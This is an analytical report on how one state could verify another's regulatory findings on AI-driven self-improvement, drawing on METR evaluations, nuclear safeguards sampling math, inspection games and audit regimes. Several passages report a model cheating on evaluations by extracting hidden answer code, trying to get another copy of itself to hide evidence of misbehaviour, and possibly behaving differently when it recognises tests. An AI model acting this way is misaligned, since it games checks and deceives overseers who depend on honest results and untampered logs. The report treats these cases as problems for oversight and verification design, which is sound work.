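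Surveys that ask only about speed can also overstate gains in value. A researcher who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times faster at making charts, but the nine extra charts may not be worth having. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a survey published in May. That month, METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly for its sample size and question framing.

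A controlled trial would normally settle a question like this. Researchers randomly decide whether a programmer may use AI on each task, then compare the results. METR has run such trials, but reported in February that they became less reliable as AI improved (METR, 2026). Some of the developers who relied most on AI did not take part, and participants held back tasks on which they expected AI to help a lot, so the trial probably underestimated the benefit. A regulator could order a company to take part, but the company would have to do some of its work more slowly for the sake of the measurement.

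Few outsiders could repeat METR's assessment. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that members of METR's team disagreed among themselves.

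Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This concern is reasonable, and it would be stronger if the reader were State B, because the evidence that would best convince B would also most help B's own companies catch up.

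### Which capabilities does the system have?

A regulator can test a model directly, so this claim is easier to check than the first two. One common measure is METR's "50% time horizon". Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

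In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
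| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR considers its tasks reliable |

The scoring rules measure different things. A regulator that wants to know whether a developer can trust the model with honest research could reasonably count cheating as failure, while one worried about what the model could do against people's wishes might give it credit for finding the hidden code. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend.

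Coding tasks with a right answer cover only part of research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested more of it by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing credits to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results.

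Both judges rejected the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't support. When AI reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

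The judges knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are a small sample, and developers have released stronger models since. Other researchers could repeat the method, but they would need new unpublished papers, because a model could look up the answers to the old ones. They would also need judges who agree. Kirgis and colleagues recall that when NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them.

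These failures are compatible with a doubling of Anthropic's pace. Staff there told METR that AI mostly helps people with research and rarely makes fully autonomous contributions. The third claim in A's file could therefore be true without reassuring B much, since a model that can't run a project alone may greatly speed up the people who can.

### Do people really approve each step?

A finding on AI self-improvement would rest mostly on records of who approved what and when. A regulator could check whether a named person authorised each large training run, reviewed each change to the code and agreed before an agent received new permissions. The company produces these records, but an inspector could compare them with computer logs and interview the people named in them.

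Agents take too many actions for people to approve each one. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. It analysed over a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. Having people spend ten seconds on each decision instead would have required about 17,000 full-time reviewers.

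A separate system reviewed agents' work afterwards, flagging about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and passing about 50 of the most serious cases to people. This may be a sensible use of people's time, but "human approval" here mostly means that people approved the arrangement and examine a few exceptions. The finding in A's file would be meaningful only if it listed the steps that need a person, such as starting a training run or changing the monitor.

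Reviewers may also approve changes without understanding them. Human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Reviewers under that pressure have a reason to click "accept" without checking carefully. An inspector could look for large changes that someone approved within seconds, or plant faulty changes and count how many the reviewers catch. The second test is better because it measures reviewers' attention directly, while the first relies on approval records.

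OpenAI reports another possible measure, which is how often people intervene in agents' work. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded. If interventions became rarer, the agents might have improved or the staff might have stopped looking, and a regulator couldn't determine which from the number alone.

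Logs are useful only if the AI agents they record can't change them. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. So a regulator should prefer records from systems that the agents don't have permission to edit, much as nuclear inspectors prefer a sealed camera to the operator's notebook.

### Is the declared project all there is?

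Even perfect evidence for the first four claims would not establish the fifth. The IAEA measured Iraq's declared fuel accurately but missed its secret programme for the same reason. Through its access to Anthropic, METR learned of three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October 2026. Without that access, it would have had to judge the company's progress from older models.

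A company can also move work from a restricted project to an unrestricted one without hiding anything. After OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model on 7 August, the computing power used for one type of training on models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week, and about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. If A's regulator attached strict conditions to one project, it would need to know what the company did with the rest of its chips. Finding undeclared projects takes other methods, such as tracking chips and electricity.

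### Why two honest regulators could disagree

Regulators may set different thresholds, as OpenAI and Anthropic have. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its 2025 rules for handling dangerous capabilities, defines the "Critical" level of AI self-improvement as fully automated AI research. One sign would be several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. Anthropic looks for AI to double the pace of progress for a sustained period. A project that AI had made three times as fast would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

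Reviewers can disagree even when they use the same threshold and much the same evidence. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a private version, where its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

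METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 still found no sustained doubling due to AI. The card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Thezvi also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the company appears to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

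Two regulators with the same data could honestly disagree about whether a company is over the threshold. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate, just below the threshold. If the true pace is three times the old rate, the same share gives 2.6, and if it is 1.3 times, the result is about 1.2. METR considers all these speeds possible.

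A finding also depends on how much effort testers put into elicitation, the process of finding the prompts, tools and computing budget that bring out a model's best performance. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a hard research problem at each attempt, a regulator that allows one attempt will probably record a failure. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A company with thousands of agents can make ten attempts, so the ten-attempt test may be closer to how it would use the model.

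The result also depends on the tester's access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version of the model without some of the usual safeguards and let it see the raw "chain of thought", the text in which the model works through a problem before answering. A tester with only the public product might mistake refusals for inability. OpenAI also kept the right to review what METR published. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

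The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and it worries that later models might learn to avoid detection. So METR found it somewhat reassuring that this model misbehaved openly, and would be more concerned if future models suddenly appeared to misbehave much less. In A's first file, agents broke the rules in four of 500 tests. If the next model broke none, it might be safer, or it might be better at recognising tests. B could not find out which by repeating the same 500 tests, because the model could recognise them every time.

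When two competent laboratories weigh the same plutonium, they use the same unit and should agree to within a small, known error. An inspector's presence doesn't change the plutonium's mass. By contrast, METR's highest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was more than 20 times its lowest, although both came from the same set of runs. The IAEA's 8 kg benchmark is based on how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody has shown that danger begins when research goes twice as fast.

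### How far agreed tests would help

Regulators could remove some of this disagreement by agreeing on the rules before anyone sees the results, since each government would otherwise favour the rule that suited it. A and B might settle the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools and the treatment of cheating, and agree to publish results under more than one scoring rule. METR published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol this way, so a reader who thinks cheating should count as success can use the higher figure.

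Raw logs would let B tell whether a model failed because a task was too hard or because a tool broke. Kirgis and colleagues released the logs for one of their two experiments so other experts can look for mistakes in their judgement. They held back the logs for the other because the original paper was still unpublished. A company would have much more to hold back, so B's experts might have to read its logs inside A, without taking copies.

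Both sides could also run tests on the same model. B could bring tasks that A's company had never seen, so that the company couldn't train its model on them, while A's staff kept the model on their own computers. B would need to verify that the tested model was the one doing the research and had the same tools and permissions. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees. Foreign officials are unlikely to get as much, but such access would help A's regulator produce findings that B could test.

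Governments have some experience of testing AI across borders. In November 2024 they launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which included bodies from the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and several other countries, but not China. In a first trial that year, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, on answers in several languages, and on whether it made things up when summarising a text. They found that small differences in method could change the results for the same model.

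A second exercise tested two models in ten languages. The institutes used other AI models to help grade the answers, but found that people still had to check the grades. In a third, published in July 2025, institutes tested agents on cybersecurity tasks and on whether they leaked sensitive information or assisted fraud. They varied settings such as the number of attempts. They found that they needed to read the agents' step-by-step records as well as the final scores, because an agent could reach an acceptable result by an unsafe route or fail due to a fault in the test.

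These institutes were on good terms and had no stake in who passed, yet even for fairly ordinary abilities they needed common settings and repeated comparison before their results meant the same thing. The first two exercises also used models that anyone could download, so each institute could run its own copy. A company would be especially unwilling to let a rival government copy an unreleased model. None of the three exercises measured how much a model speeds up AI research.

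## How much does an approval prove, and how many should be re-checked?

Agreed tests would help State B understand State A's findings, but someone would still have to repeat some of the tests to learn whether the findings are true. An international reviewer would probably have too few experts to repeat them all, so it would have to judge how much an approval proves by itself and how many approvals to re-check by repeating part of the regulator's examination. Probability theory can answer both questions given the necessary inputs. Nobody has measured these inputs for AI self-improvement, so this section uses illustrative values.

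### Why independence matters more than skill

Suppose 5% of the projects that A's developers propose would breach the agreed rule. A's regulator approves 95% of the compliant projects, but it also approves 20% of the breaches because its tests miss them. Out of 10,000 proposals, 500 are breaches, and the regulator approves 9,025 compliant projects and 100 breaches. The chance that an approved project is a breach is therefore 100 in 9,125, so the approval lowers B's estimate of that chance from 5% to about 1.1%.

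If the regulator shields its developers and approves 90% of the breaches, it approves 450 of them along with the same 9,025 compliant projects. The chance that an approved project is a breach is then about 4.7%, so B has learned almost nothing from the approval.

Both results come from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(breach, given approval) = b × m / (b × m + (1 − b) × c)

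Here b is the share of proposals that are breaches, m is the share of breaches that the regulator approves, and c is the share of compliant proposals that it approves. If m and c are equal, an approval is no evidence that a proposal is compliant.

Better tests would hardly help in the second case, because the regulator knowingly approves most of the breaches it finds. It might miss 20% of breaches by accident and approve seven in eight of the rest, so that 90% of all breaches are approved. With perfect tests it would still approve seven in eight, and the chance of a breach after approval would fall only from 4.7% to 4.6%. For the independent regulator, cutting accidental misses from 20% to 5% would lower that chance from 1.1% to about 0.3%.

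An honest regulator's approvals would be just as uninformative if its tests were useless, but B can examine tests more easily than motives. Counting refusals wouldn't quickly show B whether a regulator is independent or shields its developers. Out of 40 proposals, the independent regulator would refuse three or four on average, and the one that shields its developers would refuse two, mostly compliant projects that it turned down by mistake.

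B may also reject the starting assumption that 5% of A's proposals are breaches. If B thinks the figure is 30%, a proposal approved by the independent regulator still has about an 8% chance of being a breach. Two rivals could therefore agree on how good a regulator is but disagree on whether its approvals are safe to accept.

### How many of 40 approvals?

Suppose A's regulator has approved 40 projects. If each has a 4.7% chance of breaching the rule, about two of the approvals will be false. The reviewer wants to re-check enough of the 40 to find at least one false approval.

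If it picks n approvals at random out of N, any particular false approval escapes selection with probability 1 − n/N. If there are d false approvals, they all escape with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^d. The reviewer chooses the probability of a miss that it can accept, β, and solves for n:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

The IAEA's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) sets out this rule. Inspectors don't know how many containers have been tampered with, so they assume a thief would empty as few as possible to get the amount he wanted. In one of the manual's examples, a store has 360 containers, each holding 0.375 kg of plutonium. A thief who wanted 8 kg would have to empty about 21 of them. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of missing the theft, they need to check only 48 containers, or 13% of the total.

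The formula is approximate because it ignores how each pick changes the odds for the next. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that in all cases relevant to safeguards, an exact calculation gives the same sample size or one up to three items smaller. For 40 approvals, two of them false, and a 10% chance of missing both, the formula gives 27.4, which rounds up to 28. The exact answer is 27. That leaves 13 approvals unchecked, and the chance that both false ones are among them is 13/40 × 12/39, or exactly 10%. The reviewer would need 36 re-checks if one approval were false and 17 if four were.

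Sampling saves much less work here than in the plutonium store, because there are few approvals and a single false one may do serious harm. Some stores of used reactor fuel have the same problem. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes stores where each sealed cask contains 19 fuel assemblies, with about 8 kg of plutonium per assembly. A thief would need to break only one seal, so inspectors must check 90 of 100 casks to have a 90% chance of finding it.

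They can do that because checking a seal takes about five minutes. METR spent eleven weeks on its assessment of Anthropic. If each re-check of an AI project took that long, one team would need almost six years to do 27.

### When a re-check misses the problem

So far we have assumed that a re-check always exposes a false approval. In practice it might miss one, for instance because the model recognises the test. If a re-check exposes a false approval only half the time, the results are much worse.

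| False approvals among 40 | Re-checks needed for 90% detection if none fails | Detection with that many re-checks if half fail | Detection from re-checking all 40 if half fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 45% | 50% |
| 2 | 27 | 56% | 75% |
| 4 | 17 | 62% | 94% |

If two approvals are false and each re-check has a 50% chance of catching a false one, re-checking every approval gives a 75% chance of finding at least one. The reviewer can't raise that chance by enlarging the sample. Reaching 90% would require a re-check that catches a false approval at least 68% of the time. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, includes the same limit in its method for nuclear inspections. Inspectors can make up for a weak instrument with a larger sample only if the instrument is good enough to reach their target when they check every item.

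Repeating all 40 re-checks would raise the 75% to 94% only if the second round's failures were independent of the first's, which would probably require different tests.

Nuclear inspectors combine quick and slow measurements. They might tip many containers to feel whether the weight is about right, then measure a few accurately. Lu and colleagues give a method for calculating how many items should get each kind of check. A reviewer of AI projects could similarly skim the logs of all 40 projects and repeat the full tests on a few. Skimming would catch crude omissions, but probably not a carefully edited log.

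Re-checks can also raise false alarms. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly contradicting an honest approval, 27 re-checks of honest approvals have a 75% chance of producing at least one. Honest regulators can disagree about AI tests, so 5% may be too low. A reviewer that accused A of cheating after every mismatch would soon lose A's cooperation. Under the IAEA's manual, a single bad item counts as a detection, but there are several possible responses, including checking everything in that group or letting the operator correct its records before another inspection. The agreement would need to specify a similar step between a mismatch and an accusation.

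A clean sample can still leave considerable doubt about a regulator. Suppose B thinks A's regulator is equally likely to be the independent one or the one that shields its developers, and 27 flawless re-checks find nothing wrong. The chance of this result is 74% if the regulator is independent and 27% if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, B should still see about a 27% chance that the regulator shields its developers. Even if A is honest, it may take years of clean re-checks to convince a suspicious rival.

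### How much detection would deter a state?

The reviewer might not need to find every false approval if the risk of discovery deterred A from issuing one. Researchers study this with inspection games, mathematical models in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is following a rule they may have reason to break. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to work on arms control in the 1960s.

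*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives the example of a passenger deciding whether to buy a ticket. Suppose the fare is €3 and the fine is €60. A passenger who never pays loses €60 at each inspection, so buying a ticket is cheaper on average if inspectors check more than one trip in 20.

The calculation for a state is the same. Suppose A gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if the reviewer catches it, compared with following the rule. With a detection probability of p, its average gain from cheating is (1 − p)G − pL. This is negative, and cheating doesn't pay, only when

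p > G / (G + L)

Avenhaus uses different symbols but derives the same condition for a state bound by an arms-control treaty.

For example, a false approval might give A a few months' lead over B, while discovery would end A's access to foreign chips, which A values three times as much as the lead. To deter A, the probability of detection must then exceed 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. If A needs only one false approval, the reviewer must re-check 11 of the 40 approvals, or 21 if re-checks miss half of false approvals.

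But suppose A expects a lasting military and economic advantage worth ten times the penalty. The detection probability must now exceed 10/11, or about 91%, which requires 37 flawless re-checks. If re-checks miss a false approval half the time, even re-checking all 40 isn't enough, because the chance of exposing the false approval is at most 50%.

As the gain G grows and the penalty L stays the same, the acceptable chance of a miss, L/(G + L), shrinks towards zero. If the gain were 100 times the penalty, the chance of detection would have to be more than 99%. L might also fall as G rises, since a state with a decisive lead might be able to ignore sanctions.

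Some analysts think the gain from cheating would be smaller. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is against a state's own interests. If that is right, governments that understood this and trusted the others not to race would have little reason to cheat, and the agreement would need little enforcement. But the argument is about superintelligence, and a government might think it could take the lead and stop well short of that.

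An agreement could also directly reduce the gain from cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers how chips could help enforce AI agreements, argues that verification makes cheating less attractive if it prevents the cheater from building a large lead. The reviewer would therefore have to expose a false approval of A's project early. If A's new model has already produced its successor by then, B may have no useful response left.

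*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this timing problem for a pause in frontier AI development. In its example, a country that starts six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with a paused leader. Two years into the pause, it would need less than six months because its stock of computing power has kept growing. That leaves the leader less time to respond to cheating, so deterrence requires more monitoring. These figures depend on assumed payoffs and an invented scenario, but they show why a sampling rate that works at the start of an agreement may not work later.

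The bigger practical difficulty is that nobody knows G or L. Avenhaus and Krieger warn that analysts can often estimate such values only very roughly or not at all. They also recall a dispute at the IAEA over using one detection probability for states with different incentives. The American statistician Carl Bennett said that officials who wanted a single probability were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". The United States and China would probably both insist on equal treatment, yet the same rate of re-checks might deter one and not the other. The shared rate would have to be high enough to deter whichever country was more tempted to cheat.

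Deterrence also protects the reviewer less than detection does. A 25% chance of discovery may deter a government that values the gain from cheating as B expects. But if B has misjudged how much A values that gain and A cheats anyway, A has a 75% chance of escaping discovery.

The reviewer could also undermine deterrence by reducing re-checks too soon. If it expects A to comply, it may see re-checks as a waste of money that only produces false alarms, but A has a reason to cheat if they stop. Avenhaus shows that an inspector can avoid this problem by announcing its inspection strategy in advance, provided the state believes the inspector will follow it. In an AI agreement, the parties could guarantee the reviewer a budget and a minimum number of re-checks, so that a few clean years did not become an excuse to cut them.

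### What would a cheating state do?

A false approval is unlikely to be a random mistake. A would choose which project to protect, but a random sample gives every project the same chance of being selected. The IAEA's manual tests its sampling rule against a strategic thief by comparing it with the best plan from game theory. For a group of 12,000 items, the two methods give samples of 470 and 479.

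This protection depends on A not knowing which approvals the reviewer will pick. Avenhaus notes that regular fare dodgers in Munich often recognise the inspectors before they can check any tickets. A's regulator would have a similar advantage if it learned of the selection early enough to tidy up the records. The reviewer should therefore choose only after A has submitted all 40 files and can no longer change them.

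Random sampling also treats every approval as equally important. The nuclear formula similarly assumes that every item in a group weighs the same. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, point out that this is generally untrue to some extent. AI projects may differ far more. One approval might cover a small experiment and another a three-month project in which agents do nearly all the research.

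The reviewer can respond by choosing cases by risk. Suppose 10 of the 40 projects are large. The reviewer could re-check all 10 and a random 10 of the other 30. If the re-checks work, it is certain to find a false approval for a large project and has a one-in-three chance of finding one for a small project. Picking 20 at random from the whole list would give it a one-in-two chance in either case. Avenhaus reports that in models of arms control, inspectors should put more effort where a cheater would gain more, and that cheating is concentrated there too. The reviewer still needs to re-check some small projects, or A could move its most valuable work into one of them.

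Whichever of the 40 declared projects the reviewer re-checks, it will not find a forty-first that A never declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a rational cheat will usually choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so the system is only about as good as its weakest check. If B has a 10% chance of discovering an undeclared project, A can cheat with a 10% risk of being caught, even if the reviewer re-checks all 40 declared projects perfectly.

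## Should an international body audit regulators or inspect developers?

To re-check an approval, an international reviewer needs access to the developer's models and records. A state might refuse this but let the reviewer audit its regulator instead. The reviewer would then judge whether the regulator has adequate laws, staff and methods, and accept its approvals if it does. Alternatively, states could let international inspectors into the company, with the regulator assisting them. Auditing the regulator exposes fewer secrets, so rival states might agree to it sooner, but it reveals less about any one project.

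### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would write minimum standards with regulators and companies, then certify the countries that meet them. It would not certify companies or projects. Two of the plan's twelve authors worked for Microsoft, which the plan would affect.

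To qualify, a country might have to license frontier models, the companies that train them, and large data centres. The suggested thresholds are 10²⁴ computing operations to train a model and about 1,000 advanced chips in a data centre. The organisation would check that the country had put the standards into law and could enforce them. Its auditors would also look at results, such as whether the rules keep unlicensed companies from renting chips.

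Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries and could stop selling them advanced chips. In a stricter version, a country would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. Governments often fail to punish violations because each hopes that others will bear the cost. Under the stricter rule, punishment would be the default, and a government that wanted to spare a trading partner would have to change its law and risk its own certificate. Trager and colleagues accept that this version would be harder to launch and could collapse if a few large markets left.

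In the hypothetical case, State A's regulator would examine the self-improvement project, and the organisation would examine the regulator. This division is meant to protect secrets, since Trager and colleagues think international scrutiny of the most advanced companies would probably spread those companies' techniques. They expect the countries where those companies are based to regulate them in line with the international standards, but State B doubts that State A would do so.

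The IDAIS Beijing statement similarly proposed that access to global markets should depend on whether a country's rules meet global standards, "as determined by an international audit". It did not say who would do the audit or whether the auditors would look beyond the text of the rules. A later IDAIS statement went a little further, suggesting that an international body could use verification methods to enforce the rules within each country.

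Senior Chinese officials expressed enthusiasm when the scientists presented the Beijing statement to them, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. But officials can welcome a list of red lines far more easily than they can let foreign auditors judge a Chinese regulator.

### What aviation audits measure

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited national aviation regulators since the 1990s. Its auditors work through hundreds of questions about a country's laws, technical staff, licensing and inspections, and the score is the percentage of satisfactory answers. The average score in 2022–2024 was 68.67% overall and 56.05% for accident investigation, according to ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022 2024*. Uniting Aviation's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* gives an overall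 average of 69% for 2025. Countries did worst at resolving known safety problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out regular inspections.

If a state's oversight is bad enough, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern". ICAO's *Safety audit results USOAP interactive viewer* explains that this is a judgement about the state's oversight and doesn't necessarily mean its airlines are unsafe. ICAO gives the technical details to all its members so they can act on them. It can't ground an aircraft itself, but the FAA can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if their regulator doesn't meet ICAO standards. China recognises foreign pilots' licences only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. The United States and China therefore already use an international standard to judge foreign regulators, though they have less to hide in aviation than in AI.

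Audits can improve oversight. Nigeria's score rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026, after the country addressed the gaps that ICAO had found (Logistafrica's *Nigeria*). After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained the country's staff, and ICAO later declared its safety concern resolved.

It is harder to know whether a better score means safer flying. A regulator could raise its score by learning what the auditors ask. Accidents are also too rare for one year's figures to show whether flying has become safer. In 2025 the accident rate fell, but more people died than the year before, according to EASA's *ICAO Analysis Reveals Major Priorities for Air Transport Safety* (2026). And an excellent score wouldn't rule out a mistake like approving the 737 MAX, because auditors check whether a regulator has qualified engineers,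 and the FAA had plenty. Auditors of AI regulators would have even less evidence, since there is no record of accidents from AI self-improvement to compare with regulators' scores.

The same difficulty arises within a single country. American states may run their own workplace safety programmes if these are at least as effective as the federal programme run by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). In *OSHA Has Not Determined If State OSH Programs Are at Least as Effective* (2011), the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General reported that OSHA still did not know whether the state programmes met this test. Some had been running for more than 30 years by then, and OSHA had legal authority over them and no rivalry with the states.

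### What happens when audits carry a penalty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, tries to assess a country's laws separately from their results. Experts from other countries first compare the laws with 40 recommendations, then judge how well the country achieves 11 outcomes, such as investigating and prosecuting money laundering. Trager and colleagues suggest a similar test for AI regulators.

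A country can score well on its laws but poorly on how effectively it applies them. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% a decade earlier, but that many still struggled to act on them effectively. An AI audit that covered only legislation would miss this gap.

Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey list" and agree to a plan to fix them. The worst go on a "black list", and the FATF asks its members to take measures against them. Banks are more suspicious of customers from listed countries, so governments work hard to get off the lists.

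Pakistan's case suggests how rivals might use such a system. The FATF put Pakistan on the grey list in 2018. By June 2021 Pakistan had completed 26 of the 27 items in its plan, but the FATF kept it on the list and added more tasks. The next month India's foreign minister told members of his party that India's efforts had kept Pakistan on the list. Pakistan said his remark proved the process was political. The FATF removed Pakistan in October 2022, after a visit to check its progress. The remaining weaknesses may have been real, but the minister's claim made it harder to believe that the decision was purely technical.

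Powerful countries can also escape blacklisting. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist Russia when Ukraine asked. The FATF decides by consensus, so a few reluctant members can prevent a listing. An international AI organisation would have the same trouble decertifying the United States or China. Its members would have to stop importing products made with American or Chinese AI, which would hurt many of them more than it would hurt the United States or China.

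### What a draft agreement gives to inspectors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty with much more direct inspection. The institute, a Californian non-profit, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if built with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The ban might last decades and would forbid A's project outright, but the draft's procedures for smaller runs could be used in an agreement that allowed some AI self-improvement.

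Two international bodies would run the agreement, an executive council and a technical body that would do the daily work. The United States and China would be the council's first members.

| Task | International bodies | National authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | The technical body reviews code and data; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing | Report each run before it starts |
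| AI chips | The technical body coordinates monitoring and approves transfers | Find clusters larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, and move them to declared sites within 120 days |
| Research on better AI methods | The technical body decides what is controlled or prohibited and coordinates interviews with researchers | Keep in touch with researchers and punish violations |
| Suspected secret sites | The council can order a "challenge inspection" if all its members agree | Give inspectors access within 24 hours |

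In this design, a Chinese inspector could stop an American training run before it began by refusing to sign off on it. Once the run was under way, China would have less power. The technical body could order a pause, but the draft lets any council member veto its decisions, so the United States could apparently block the order. It could also block a challenge inspection on its own territory.

The draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members requested none in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may fear that an inspection will find nothing and embarrass them, or that the other side will demand one in return. The right to inspect may still deter some cheating, but its effect is hard to measure if no one uses it.

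Another weakness has grown since Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement. They thought it much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing model isn't doing dangerous research. In August 2025 they considered this difficulty manageable, because models did not obviously seem able to advance such research much. A year later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, by the company's own measurements. An agreement signed now would have to cover how companies use their existing models, which would require more intrusive inspection than the draft was designed for.

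Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once. They sketch six stages, as an illustration rather than a recommendation:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration and begin tracking chips and sharing information.
2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems each year, and announce large training runs in advance.
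3. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Countries use the time to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. They build it with safeguards in place.

By December 2026, the two countries had an incident channel, which belongs to the second stage, but they had not announced yearly reports or advance notice of training runs. Advance notice would be a useful next step for B, which might otherwise not learn of A's project until it was finished.

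### Who acts on what the inspectors find?

Some critics doubt that international inspectorates can be relied on this heavily. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, values the technical work of the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, but notes that both depend on powerful states to act on their findings.

In 2021 the OPCW suspended some of Syria's membership rights for violating the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Russia's support for Syria prevented stronger action in the UN Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. In November of that year, Wasil noted that the OPCW had not opened an official investigation. He draws a similar lesson from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which weakened after President Trump withdrew the United States and reimposed sanctions. Inspectors were still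 checking Iran's compliance, but a new American government no longer thought the deal worth keeping.

These cases also count against certification, which depends on governments to impose the trade penalties. As a last resort, Scher and colleagues would let a country act alone, using cyberattacks or military strikes on another country's AI hardware if there is credible evidence that the other country is building superintelligence. This would give B a way round A's veto, but it could start a war over disputed evidence, and the council would review the action only afterwards.

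### Weak, captured and obedient regulators

Suppose A's regulator has three engineers to examine 40 projects a year. An auditor could see from the staff list that this is too few, then confirm it by finding files in which nobody had questioned the company's results. The regulator might welcome the criticism, because it would support a request for a bigger budget. Inspecting the company would also catch the errors the regulator missed, but fixing the regulator costs less than doing its work indefinitely.

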